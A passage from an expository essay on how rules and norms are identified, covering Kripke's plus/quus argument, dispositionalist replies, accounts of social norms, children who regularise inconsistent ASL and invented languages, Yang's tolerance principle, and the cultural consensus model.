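The two definitions of "uncle" agree about every relative on Goodenough's list and differ only over a man nobody had needed to classify before. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that the same problem arises for every rule, even in arithmetic, where people feel surest of what they mean. He drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, though he admitted Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version. Kripke asked what fact about a person makes it true that they have been following one rule rather than another. Realists and defenders of the limit view both assume there is such a fact but disagree about what it is.

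### Plus and quus

Suppose Ada has done a great many sums, all with numbers smaller than 57. Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the right answer was 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but he claims that Ada has never used "+" for addition. She has used it for another function, *quus*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* defines as Kripke did:

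- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Question | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Plus and quus give the same result for all 3,249 (57 × 57) ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Even if Ada has worked through them all, her answers are equally probable on either hypothesis, however often she slips. Her answer of 125 to the new question is good evidence against quus, because somebody following quus would give that answer only by accident. But the sceptic can then replace 57 with a number larger than any she has met, and can do so after each new answer.

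An observer who only wants to predict Ada's answers needn't worry much, because anyone who starts out thinking plus a thousand times more likely than quus will still think so after 3,249 sums. Kripke's sceptic, however, wants to know what makes the quus hypothesis false, even though he calls it "wild" himself and grants that Ada calculates perfectly and remembers everything she has ever done. Saying that plus is simpler doesn't answer him, because simplicity is a reason for preferring one account of the facts to another, and he doubts that there is any fact here to describe. He also demands that whatever fact Ada produces should show why she ought to answer 125.

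Ada might reply that she was following instructions. To add 68 and 57, she counts out 68 marbles, then 57 more, then counts the whole heap. The sceptic answers that she has only ever counted heaps up to a certain size, so by "count" she may have meant *quount*, which matches counting up to that size and differs beyond it. If she explains "count" with another instruction, he can reinterpret that too.

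### What Ada would have said

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, Ada may have been ready to answer 125 to 68 + 57 long before anybody asked. *Dispositionalism* is the view that such dispositions, or tendencies to respond, determine what a person means. On this view, as Kripke put it in a passage that Jackman quotes, to say that Ada meant plus is to say that she would have answered 125 if asked. This rules out quus, but Kripke thought dispositionalism failed for other reasons.

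One problem is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that Ada would die before she finished reading them, so she has no tendency to give their sum. The sceptic can define a function, *skaddition*, that matches addition for every pair she could deal with and gives 5 for the rest. This problem would remain even if Ada never made a mistake.

The problem of error, by contrast, would remain even if she lived for ever and answered every possible question. People are disposed to make certain mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would naturally say that he means addition and gets these sums wrong. But if he means whatever function matches his answers, he means one whose value for 6 and 5 is 10, and he has answered correctly. Whatever he would say is then what he should say, so he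 can't make a mistake.

Random slips are less of a problem. Suppose Ada handles each column of a long sum correctly 99% of the time. Over 69 columns, her chance of getting them all right is 0.99⁶⁹, or just under 50%, so she would get the whole sum wrong slightly more often than not. But her wrong answers would scatter over a huge range, and none would come up nearly as often as the right one. A dispositionalist could therefore say that she means the function that matches her most frequent answer to each sum. This doesn't work for the man who always answers 10, because his most frequent answer is the wrong one.

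### Under ideal conditions

The obvious repair is to look at what people would answer under ideal conditions. This is the strongest form of the limit view, since it sets aside inattention and ignorance as well as random noise. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal.

Kripke considered two ways of describing the conditions. A dispositionalist might describe them physically, for example by supposing that Ada had a far bigger brain and a far longer life. Kripke replied that nobody knows what she would then say. She might go mad, or start answering by a rule like quus. The dispositionalist might instead suppose that Ada had the means to carry out her intentions about very large numbers. She would then certainly give their sum if she intended to add, but the sceptic had asked what makes it true that she intends to add and not to quadd.

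The first half of this argument seems to demand too much. A poison is lethal even if someone who swallows it takes an antidote in time, and we can call it lethal without listing every possible antidote. The column method also makes sums with very large numbers seem less far beyond Ada's reach. Each column has two digits and possibly a carried 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and Ada has a settled way of handling each. A dispositionalist can say that she would handle the next column in the same way wherever it came in the sum, and that dying halfway through would interfere with this tendency much as an antidote interferes with a poison. The sceptic will ask what "the same way" means, but he now has to suppose that how Ada handles a column depends on how far along it is, which is a claim about her tendencies and could be false. This seems a good answer to the problem of finite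 data, but it helps less with error, because a regular mistake is as much a part of how somebody handles columns as a correct step.

*Meaning, mistake and miscalculation*, a defence of dispositionalism, uses an idea from the philosopher Simon Blackburn to address the problem of error. It proposes that a person's "extended" dispositions fix what a word applies to, and argues that for many ordinary words, nobody could coherently be disposed to make systematic mistakes. For example, if the man who answers 10 to 6 + 5 puts six coins beside five, counts eleven and withdraws his answer, his wider tendencies show that he had made a mistake. If no amount of counting would change his answer, it is much less obvious that he means addition.

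We still need to explain why the answer he gives after counting should outrank the one he gave before. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, describes the general form of this challenge. People give different answers when they are rested and when they are tired or drunk. A dispositionalist has to say why the rested answers determine what people mean, without assuming that those answers are the correct ones, which would be circular.

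Jared Warren's 2020 account is the most discussed recent attempt to avoid the circle. According to Berg, Warren holds that Ada means addition if her disposition to give the sum meets three conditions.

- **Normal:** nothing is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. Warren looks to the circumstances in which her cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed to decide what counts as interference, so oxygen does not.
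- **General:** she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.
- **Stable:** the share of other answers approaches zero as her independent attempts increase.

The stability condition describes a literal limit, and Berg objects to it using a variant of quus. Under this rule, the right answer to Ada's nth attempt at 68 + 57 is 5 if n is prime and 125 otherwise. If she always says 125, she breaks the rule only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes make up 25% of the first hundred numbers, 16.8% of the first thousand and about 7.8% of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero. She therefore passes the stability test for this strange rule as well as she does for addition.

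A stricter test would exclude the strange rule, but also ordinary people, who make occasional mistakes. Berg's condition as worded is already demanding, since the error rate of somebody who slips once in a hundred attempts will settle near 1%, not zero. If a dispositionalist relaxes the condition to allow for that 1%, a rule that requires 5 on every thousandth attempt will also pass. Any margin that allows for mistakes will also allow rival rules whose odd cases are just as rare.

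Berg's main objection applies even to ordinary words, without strange functions. A man who can't tell elms from beeches might call them both "elms", even in good light and with a clear head. By Warren's conditions, he means "elm or beech" by "elm", so he is right when he calls a beech an elm. Yet he believes that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. Warren concedes that some errors may occur even in normal situations. Berg asks what makes them errors, since the dispositions in those situations were supposed to set the standard. Removing more sources of error doesn't explain what makes something an error.

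This is a serious difficulty for any account that looks only at how one person sorts trees. But the man probably also tends to defer to people who know about trees, which would explain why "elm" does not cover beeches when he says it. Berg allows for this reply but objects that the standard then lies outside the speaker, which is hardly a problem for somebody who wants to know the rules of a group.

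A realist may say that meaning plus is a fact of its own kind, which can't be explained in other terms. Kripke called this move "desperate", though he admitted it might be irrefutable. It doesn't explain how a state of a finite mind could settle the right answer in infinitely many cases that nobody has considered, or how Ada can know, without working it out, that she is in that state.

### Whether everybody can be wrong

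In his own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up the search for a fact that constitutes meaning. On his account, people are entitled to say that Ada means plus when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. On a bolder theory, an answer is correct if and only if it agrees with what other people say. This theory at least allows Ada to make mistakes, because her answers can differ from other people's.

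The bolder theory rules out the possibility that everybody makes the same mistake. Paul Boghossian pointed this out using cows that look like horses. If everyone who saw them on a dark night would call them "horses", then under the theory "horse" would be the correct word for them. Wright (1984) holds that a community does no better than a solitary speaker at giving words an objective meaning, although a "thinner" notion of correct use survives.

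Whether a whole group can err depends partly on the kind of mistake. Reiland, in *Linguistic Mistakes*, separates factual mistakes, such as taking a German for an Englishman, from linguistic ones, such as using "arcane" to mean ancient. A whole group can easily make a factual mistake. A village that forbids eating poisonous mushrooms may eat a slow-acting kind every autumn, and so break its own rule without anybody noticing. Reiland argues that individuals can make linguistic mistakes because meaning belongs to a public language. But if every speaker of English used "arcane" to mean ancient, it is hard to see what would make them all wrong. It is similarly hard to see how the whole village could be wrong about whether it forbids poisonous mushrooms.

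Practices of correction make it easier to explain how a whole group can be mistaken. Suppose every shop in a town uses a printed table that gives 68 + 57 as 115, because the printer forgot to carry the 1. Everyone answers 115, and teachers correct any child who says 125. Then somebody combines a pile of 68 coins with a pile of 57 and counts 125. The neighbours count again, get the same result, and throw the table away. The town had been wrong by its own standard, because its people already let a careful count overrule a table. An observer who had recorded only the answers and the teachers' corrections would have got the rule wrong.

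The townspeople also treat their old answers as mistakes, and customers who paid too little may offer the shops the difference. This distinguishes a correction from a change of rule. When a country switches to driving on the other side of the road, its drivers don't conclude that they had been on the wrong side until then. So what people say about their past answers provides evidence about the rule that the answers alone cannot, much like the reactions Goodenough provoked by his blunders on Truk.

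A defender of the limit view can accept all this and say that the rule is whatever the town's corrections would eventually lead to. But people can also talk one another out of true beliefs, so the defender still has to say which changes of mind count as corrections. If the townspeople would also miscount the coins, in every circumstance and forever, then on the limit view 115 is correct by the town's rule. A realist can insist that the whole town is wrong, but has to explain what makes it wrong. Mathematics alone can't explain this, because it determines the sum of 68 and 57 but not whether the town's "+" stands for addition.

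### Whether "correct" implies "ought"

Kripke thought that almost all the objections to dispositionalism came down to the objection that dispositions concern what people do, whereas meaning concerns what they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) traces the standard argument for this claim about meaning to Boghossian. According to this argument, if "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to something if and only if the thing is green, so a speaker ought to apply the word if and only if the thing is green.

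Hardly anybody disputes the claim about correctness, but the step from it to "ought" is harder to defend. Nobody can apply "green" to every green thing, and a duty that nobody can fulfil seems odd. Some defenders therefore say only that speakers *may* apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green. Their opponents reply that calling a use of a word "correct" may only mean that it is true, without implying that anybody should use the word that way.

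*The structure of semantic norms* (Kaplan 2022) quotes an example from Gideon Rosen that uses Kripke's own sum. An adult is playing number games with a child who is getting frustrated. To cheer her up, he deliberately says that 68 + 57 is 126. The answer is incorrect, but Rosen thinks the adult had no reason at all not to give it. Reiland mentions a similar point by Jeff Speaks, that a person who says something false as a joke does not seem to have used the words incorrectly. Even if people should assert only what is true, that may be a rule about assertion, which is one of the things people do with words, and not a consequence of what the words mean.

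Kaplan suggests that meaning might involve norms that give people powers rather than duties. A law that authorises a governor to pardon criminals does not oblige her to pardon anyone. The norms of meaning could likewise give speakers a power without requiring them to use it on particular occasions. If so, the existence of permissible lies and deliberate errors would not count against the view that meaning is normative. Kaplan offers this as a neglected possibility and does not claim to have shown that the view is true.

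The error argument, which Berg states without any "ought", holds whichever side is right. An account of what "+" means has to explain why 126 is the wrong answer, even if the adult did nothing wrong in giving it. But if correctness implies no "ought", Kripke's more general objection is much weaker, since a description would then be enough if it correctly separated right answers from wrong ones. Social norms differ from arithmetic here, because Hart's man who keeps his hat on in church gives the congregation grounds for complaint and the adult who said 126 does not.

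### What present accounts say a social norm is

Researchers who study social norms mostly leave Kripke's sceptic aside and ask what has to be true of a group for it to have a norm. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a group has a norm if enough of its members know of a rule and prefer to follow it as long as they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they ought to. The preference is *conditional*, because people who lose these expectations may no longer want to comply. The people whose conduct and opinions matter to someone in this way form their *reference network*. Westra and Andrews note in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that this network need not be local. Emigrants may keep following the norms of a country they have left.

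Suppose that 90 out of 100 passengers at a bus stop prefer to queue as long as they expect most of the others to queue and to want them to queue too. One evening a rumour spreads that the last bus is coming, everybody expects a scramble, and all 90 push. On Bicchieri's account the norm still exists, even though an observer would see nobody queuing, because the passengers' conditional preferences have not changed. The passengers can also be wrong about one another, for example if each privately thinks queuing is pointless but believes the rest insist on it.

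This supports realism in one sense, since the norm is a fact about the group that can stay the same while behaviour changes. But that fact consists of what individuals want and believe, and their beliefs must have definite content. Kripke's sceptic could ask what makes it true that the passengers expect one another to queue, rather than do something that differs from queuing only at bus stops nobody has visited yet. Bicchieri's account assumes there is an answer, as nearly all social science does.

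In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes starts from behaviour instead. She divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary (what people say about what is allowed, required or forbidden). Doing what others do counts as compliance, rather than mere conformity, to the extent that it fits what the group enforces or says. A rule can then be a spoken or written statement, or a standard that members or outside observers infer from these kinds of behaviour. Heyes proposes that young children comply and enforce through general learning processes that many animals share, and later learn from other people how to think explicitly about rules. She is arguing against the view that humans inherit a mental system specialised for storing and applying social rules.

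Some of her evidence complicates the inference from reactions to rules. Humans and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and Heyes suggests that much early enforcement comes from this. A child who sees something unusual feels uneasy and becomes less friendly. This has the effect of a punishment, although the child doesn't intend one and has no rule in mind. If adults react this way too, they would sometimes scowl at a driver who had only departed from a habit. Comments are not entirely reliable evidence of a rule either. In a study by Roberts and colleagues that Heyes describes, children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with words such as "that's not allowed".

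In such cases the observer may not simply be misled, because people who treat a habit as a rule may turn it into one. Heyes's account is compatible with realism but does not require it. The standards she describes could be facts about the group that its members discover, or summaries that the members and the observer construct.

Westra and Andrews rely even less on rules in people's heads. They propose that scientists begin with a *normative regularity*, "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained if other people give members an incentive to conform, by punishing departures or rewarding compliance. Most people open doors with their right hands, but nobody minds if someone uses the left, so this is only a regularity. Jumping a queue draws hostile reactions, so queuing is a normative regularity.

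Their *pluralism* is the claim that many different psychological processes can sustain such patterns, even within one community. People may learn a norm by being taught it explicitly, working out what others expect, copying the majority, or being rewarded and punished. In Westra and Andrews's example, somebody who stands still on an escalator gets jostled by people walking past and comes to prefer walking. That person need not represent a rule or anyone's opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition, sentence-like rules in the mind would help to explain how norms can be so specific, but if the sentences had to be in a natural language such as English, infants and animals could not have norms.

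Westra and Andrews therefore remove one reason for rejecting realism, namely that investigators often fail to find a rule in anybody's head. The norm can be a real feature of the group even if its members have different things in their minds, much as Trukese or English speakers might sort their relatives by different criteria and still agree on what to call them. But a normative regularity, as they describe it, consists of behaviour and reactions, so it gives little support to a realist who thinks the norm is something more than these. It also faces the problem of finite data, since past reactions, like past sums, fit more than one way of going on. If the escalator breaks down and people have to use it as a staircase, past jostling does not settle whether they may stand on it.

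Their definition also excludes ideals that people profess but do not live by. The Mescalero who said that a couple should live apart from both sets of parents, but then settled next door to them, would have no normative regularity of living apart. Westra and Andrews accept this result because they want a category for research, not one that captures everything people call a norm. Bicchieri's account could still count the ideal as a norm if enough Mescalero would prefer to follow it, given the expectation that others would follow it and would want them to follow it too.

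## Children who learn a regular language from irregular speech

Unlike the anthropologists on Truk and Rotuma, who could ask people about their rules, a child learning a first language mostly has to work the rules out from what other people say. Those people usually speak the language well. However, Newport (2016) reports in *Statistical language learning* that only 5–10% of deaf signers are native users of American Sign Language (ASL), so many deaf children learn it solely from parents who took it up late and use its complex forms inconsistently. These children still come to sign much more regularly than their parents. Either they have found the rule behind their parents' mistakes or they have made up their own.

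### Simon and his parents

Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, studied one such child, whom they called Simon. His deaf parents had both learned ASL after age 15 and were his only source of the language. When Simon was seven, the researchers tested his command of ASL morphology, which is how signers build signs from smaller meaningful parts. They compared him with his parents and with eight children whose parents were native signers.

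In a single ASL verb of motion, the shape of the hand can show what kind of thing is moving while the hand's movement shows its path, so a signer can get one morpheme right and another wrong. Newport reports that Simon's parents produced the morphemes in these verbs correctly about 70–75% of the time, and Simon almost 90% of the time. On most morphemes, he did as well as the eight children with native-signing parents.

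Simon did less well on classifiers, the handshapes that stand for kinds of objects. These form a complicated system that even children with native-signing parents learn late. He used them more consistently than his parents did, but he didn't make them fully regular.

The pattern of his parents' errors helps to explain his success. In an invented example, a parent signs a morpheme correctly 72 times in 100 and uses four wrong forms seven times each. The correct form is then about ten times as common as each wrong one, so a child who adopts the most common form will get it right without knowing anything else about ASL. Scattered errors like these are harmless in the same way as Ada's random slips in long sums.

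Simon's parents made one error more consistently than their others. For vehicles, they most often used a handshape that is not typical of ASL, and Simon adopted it and used it consistently. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, consider this the strongest evidence that he was regularising his parents' signing rather than learning ASL from somebody else. One child is weak evidence for a general claim, but they also report similar results for three deaf children whose hearing parents had learned ASL late.

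### Languages made inconsistent on purpose

Researchers can't control how badly a child's parents sign, so Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport invented small languages and decided how inconsistent to make them. In the first experiment in their *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (2005), 40 adults learned a 51-word language over six sessions by watching video scenes and hearing sentences that described them. The language had two determiners, small words comparable to "the". Depending on the group, a determiner followed 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the nouns. Nothing in the sentence predicted when it would appear, and the rest of the grammar was completely regular.

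When the adults described new scenes, they used determiners about as often as they had heard them, a pattern called *frequency matching*. A group average of 60% could also arise if six in ten adults always used the determiner and the rest never did, so the researchers also looked at individuals. Of the 37 adults who had learned enough words to take this test, 31 used determiners more than 10% but less than 90% of the time.

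In the second experiment, they taught a simpler language of 17 words to eight adults and 15 children with an average age of about six. The language had one determiner, which followed every noun in one version and 60% of nouns in the other. Five of the seven children who heard the inconsistent version treated the determiner systematically, but four of those five always left it out.

Although this looks like a rule in favour of the rarer form, leaving out the determiner may have been more common from a child's point of view. The experimenter had also taught the nouns on their own in vocabulary lessons, and counting those, only 35% of the nouns the children heard had a determiner. That can't explain everything the children did, because among the eight who heard a determiner after every noun in a sentence, two still dropped it and one used it only in sentences whose verb took an object.

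The experiment had only four adults in each group, and the difference between adults and children was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers compared the children with adults from the first experiment.

The children also rated sentences by pointing to one of four faces, from sad to happy. Those who heard the inconsistent language gave an average of 3.54 out of 4 to sentences with the determiner in the right place and 2.52 to sentences without it. Most of this group left the determiner out when they spoke, yet as a group they preferred sentences that included it. Someone who had only recorded their speech would have inferred the opposite preference. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance allows for such a gap. A later paper, *When regularization gets it wrong*, takes a similar view, stating in its subtitle that children oversimplify "only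 in production".

In a later experiment that Newport describes, every noun had a determiner, which made omission easier to interpret. The determiner was *ka* 67% of the time and *po* 33%, at random. Adults reproduced these proportions almost exactly, but children aged five and six said *ka* about 90% of the time. This is *regularisation*, or frequency boosting, in which learners use a form more consistently than the people they learned it from. The children's habit would have worked better than the adults' for guessing the next determiner. Someone who says *ka* 90% of the time will match the source about 64% of the time (0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.33), compared with 56% for someone who copies the proportions.

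Adults also regularise a language if it is inconsistent enough. In their 2009 experiments, Hudson Kam and Newport gave adults one main determiner and a varying number of alternatives. With few alternatives, the adults matched the frequencies they had heard, but with many, they produced the main determiner almost all the time. When each rare determiner had its own consistent context, adults learned them all, so unpredictability, not rarity alone, had led them to regularise.

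One proposed explanation is that children have less memory for complicated variation and fall back on the form they know best. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* casts doubt on this as the main cause, citing other experiments in which limited memory did not necessarily lead to more regularisation.

### A learner with ten tokens

A very simple learner can boost the frequency of the more common form without any knowledge of language. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014) describe a mathematical model of such a learner in *When learners surpass their models*. The learner is like a child with ten tokens divided between *ka* and *po*. Each time the child hears *ka*, one token moves from *po* to *ka*, unless all ten are there already. Hearing *po* does the reverse. When the child speaks, the probability of saying each word is its share of the tokens.

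If the source says *ka* twice as often as *po*, tokens move towards *ka* more often than away from it. In the long run, the child has all ten tokens on *ka* about half the time, nine about a quarter of the time, eight about an eighth, and so on. The average is nine tokens, so the child says *ka* 90% of the time.

In general, if the source uses a form with probability ν, and λ = ν / (1 − ν), a learner with L tokens will eventually use it with probability

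1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1) / (λᴸ⁺¹ − 1) − 1 / (λ − 1)].

For a source that says *ka* two-thirds of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Tokens | How often the learner says *ka* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

With one token, the learner repeats whatever came last and so matches the source. With more tokens, each example changes the learner less and the boosting is stronger. Mandelshtam and Komarova prove that a learner with more than one token always exaggerates a form that the source uses more than half the time, whether or not that form is correct. Such a learner would surpass Simon's parents on most morphemes but also adopt their handshape for vehicles.

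### How many exceptions a rule can bear

Simon's parents might sign the same verb correctly one time and wrongly the next. Children learning English face a different problem, since the past tense of "go" is always "went". They have to decide whether adding "-ed" is a rule for new verbs even though some familiar verbs never follow it.

The linguist Charles Yang proposed the *tolerance principle* to explain how children decide whether a rule is productive, meaning that they extend it to new items. In *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, Yang states that a rule covering N items is productive if and only if it has at most N / ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 items, 100 / 4.605 is about 21.7, so a productive rule can have up to 21 exceptions. If there are more, the learner memorises the items that follow the pattern and doesn't extend it.

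| Items | Exceptions allowed | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 144 | 14% |

A child who knows few words can therefore tolerate proportionally more exceptions than an adult can.

*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) traces the formula to the assumption that speakers looking up a word check the exceptions first and apply the rule only if they find none. According to *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022), the principle is essentially a conjecture that children choose whichever system has the shorter expected access time.

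The threshold comes from comparing how long it takes to find a verb with and without a rule. For example, a speaker might know 100 verbs, with the most common used twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on, roughly as in real languages. Without a rule, the speaker searches a list of all 100, ordered by frequency, which takes 19.3 steps on average. With a rule and 21 exceptions, the speaker searches the exceptions first and applies the rule if the verb isn't there. An exception takes about 5.8 steps to find, and a regular verb always takes 21. If exceptions are no more common than other verbs, the average is 0.21 × 5.8 + 0.79 × 21, or about 17.8 steps, so the rule saves time. With 24 exceptions the average is 19.8, so memorising every verb is quicker. The exact limit in this example is 23 exceptions, slightly more than N / ln N gives.

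The result depends heavily on the assumption that exceptions are no more common than other verbs, but many of the most common English verbs, such as "be", "have" and "go", are irregular. If the exceptions were the most common verbs, every regular verb would come after the last exception in the full list. The rule would then save time however many exceptions there were, and there would be no threshold. Critics can also question whether people search their memories one word at a time, or whether the analyst has counted the right words. "Sing" is an exception among all verbs but follows a pattern with "ring", so its status depends on which rule the analyst is testing.

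Researchers also dispute whether productivity has a sharp threshold. *The threshold of rule productivity in infants* contrasts Yang's tolerance principle, on which a learner has either a fully productive rule or no rule, with theories in which people extend patterns by analogy with words they know. Those theories predict that children will sometimes invent irregular forms, such as "wope" for the past tense of "wipe". In one study, the rate of such errors was only 0.02%, which favours the tolerance principle. This is weaker evidence against a theory in which children find analogies with the many "-ed" verbs much more persuasive than analogies with irregular verbs.

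### From verbs to strangers' names

Social conventions have exceptions too. *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions*, a recent study by Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, uses the principle to explain how adults adopt conventions. It reanalyses experiments with a "name game", in which pairs of people in a network see an unfamiliar face and each type a name for it. They earn money if the names match and lose money if they don't, then move on to new partners. No name is correct at the start, but over roughly 20 to 30 rounds one name takes over.

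*How People Learn Social Norms*, a summary of the study, reports that the reanalysis covered 264 people in networks of 24 to 96. The researchers reconstructed what each player had seen and tried to predict the name that player would type next. With a memory of 12 encounters, the tolerance principle allows 12 / ln 12 exceptions, which rounds down to 4, so a player should settle on a name once it fills 8 of the 12 places. Until then, the player chooses more loosely from the names in memory.

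| Assumption about the player | Correct predictions once memory was full |
|---|---|
| Settles on a name at the threshold | 87.9% |
| Copies the most recent successful name | 81.1% |
| Always chooses the commonest name in memory | 75.2% |

Even before they settled, these adults chose the leading name somewhat more often than its share of their memory. When it made up 48% of a player's memory, players chose it about 61% of the time. Matching frequencies would have produced 48%, and always picking the most common name would have produced 100%.

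The threshold also helps explain how a minority can overturn a convention. In other experiments, researchers planted dissenters who all insisted on a new name, and players abandoned the old one when dissenters made up about 25% of the network. Meeting five or more dissenters among their last 12 partners is enough to unsettle the old name for a player. If partners are drawn independently, the chance of this is about 0.4% when dissenters make up 10% of the network and about 16% when they make up 25%. Unsettled players start trying other names, which adds to the exceptions that everyone else meets. The model in which players copy the last successful name wrongly predicted that 10% would be enough.

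Guilbeault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment, with its plans fixed in advance. Pairs of people had to infer non-linguistic patterns from signals with controlled amounts of noise. The tolerance principle reproduced the participants' rates of learning better than the alternatives, which across the whole study included Bayesian inference.

These results are good evidence that people settle on a convention at a threshold, but weaker evidence for Yang's explanation of it. In language the principle counts different words, and *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* notes that repeating the same word makes no difference. In the name game, however, the eight places in a player's memory can all hold the same name for the same face. It is also unclear why a player would search a list of exceptions before typing a name. A rule of thumb such as "settle when two-thirds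 of people agree" gives the same threshold for 12 encounters, so only results for other memory sizes could distinguish it from Yang's explanation.

What the players adopt is also less than a norm in Hart's sense. Both partners lose money when they fail to match, but nobody has to think that a player who types a different name has done anything wrong.

### Finding a rule or making one

In the experiment with *ka* and *po*, the researchers scattered the two words at random, so there was no rule to find. The adults who matched the proportions therefore reproduced the language more accurately than the children who said *ka* 90% of the time. Simon did much the same thing as those children, but it brought his signing closer to that of native signers. We therefore can't tell from regular output whether a learner has recovered a norm or created one.

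Simon's agreement with native signers he had not met is better evidence. A general preference for consistency could explain why he settled on one form for each meaning, but not why that form was so often the one native signers use, since many others would have been just as consistent. The best explanation is that his parents had learned those forms, imperfectly, from a community that already used them. Simon may have added the consistency himself to forms that came from ASL. His vehicle handshape supports this, because he made the most common form at home regular even though it was not the usual ASL form.

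Comparing learners who have had the same input can also help. If they all adopt one form, something in the input probably favoured it. In the 2005 experiment, children who heard the same language arrived at different systems, so at least some of those systems came from the children. Researchers can also build a language that goes against a suspected bias. Newport describes an experiment by Jennifer Culbertson and colleagues with invented languages in which the order of nouns and their modifiers varied. Most languages tend to put the different kinds of modifier on the same side of the noun. Adults shifted the invented languages slightly towards this pattern, whereas frequency boosting alone would only have exaggerated whichever order they had heard most.

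Simon's case is a problem for a limit view based on his parents' behaviour. As at the red light, more observations would not have brought their 70–75% accuracy closer to 100%. Better conditions might not have helped much either, since late learners can keep using forms inconsistently after years of practice. A defender could use the behaviour of all signers instead, but most signers are not native users. To get the standard that Singleton and Newport used, the defender has to give native signers more weight and justify this without assuming they are right.

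A realist can say that ASL has a standard and that Simon's handshape for vehicles was a mistake, even though nobody around him could have told him. This fits the evidence well, but the realist has to say whose standard counts. Native signers might correct the handshape, but it was the normal way to talk about a car in Simon's home.

The same question arises when a whole group of children regularises what it hears. Hudson Kam and Newport describe a study by Ulla-Britt Kotsinas of immigrants' children in Stockholm, who learned Swedish mainly from adults who had learned it late. The children spoke more consistently than their parents, but they did not speak the vernacular of ethnic Swedes. They had learned some rules wrongly by the standard of that vernacular, but they may have started a new norm in their own neighbourhood, if they also treated a newcomer who spoke differently as making mistakes.

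## Finding the shared answer when informants disagree

An anthropologist can ask informants about their group's rules, but informants often contradict one another, and a newcomer has no list of right answers to check them against. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a statistical method for this problem, the *cultural consensus model*. It uses the agreement among informants to estimate how much each of them knows, then gives the better informed more weight in working out the group's answers.

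The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares finding the shared answer to recovering a lost test key from the answers of the people who know most, which is possible only under specific conditions. Tennis players will mostly agree on questions about tennis because they know the answers, while people who have never played will have to guess and so will agree less often.

### What the model assumes

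Romney and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **One shared key:** each question has a single correct answer, which is the same for all the informants. "Correct" means correct by the group's standard.
- **Independent errors:** informants agree only because they know the answer or happen to guess alike. They do not copy one another or share a source of mistakes.
- **Equal knowledge across questions:** some informants know more than others, but each is as likely to know the answer to one question as to any other.

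People who don't know an answer guess. In the simplest version, with yes-or-no questions, a guesser is as likely to say yes as no.

The observer at the red light had only totals, so he or she could not tell a 12% error rate from a habit. The anthropologist has many answers from each person and can estimate people's error rates by comparing their answers.

### Working back from agreement

Romney and colleagues call the probability that an informant knows an answer the informant's *competence*, D. Unlike Chomsky's competence, this is just a number between 0 and 1. An informant knows the answer with probability D and guesses correctly half the rest of the time, so the probability of a right answer is

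D + (1 − D)/2 = (1 + D)/2.

Two informants agree on a yes-or-no question if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is

(1 + D₁)/2 × (1 + D₂)/2 + (1 − D₁)/2 × (1 − D₂)/2 = (1 + D₁D₂)/2.

If two informants agree on a share A of the questions, the product of their competences is 2A − 1. This formula doesn't include the correct answers, so the anthropologist can use it without knowing them. One pair gives only a product, but three informants form three pairs, which is enough to work out each person's competence.

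In an invented example, Rosa, Luis and Marta answer a long list of questions about their village.

| Pair | Agreement | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Luis | 77% | 0.54 |
| Rosa and Marta | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| Luis and Marta | 65% | 0.30 |

Multiplying the two products that involve Rosa and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence: 0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.81. Her competence is therefore 0.9. Luis's is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6, and Marta's is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. Rosa gives the right answer 95% of the time, Luis 80% and Marta 75%.

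Now suppose that Rosa answers yes to a question and the other two answer no. The probability of these three answers is:

- **If yes is correct:** 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0475
- **If no is correct:** 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.03

Each informant's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 + D)/(1 − D), which is 19 for Rosa, 4 for Luis and 3 for Marta. Luis and Marta both answered no, so together they multiply the odds of no by 4 × 3 = 12. An anthropologist who thought yes and no equally likely beforehand should now favour yes by 19 to 12, a probability of about 61%, although a majority vote would have chosen no.

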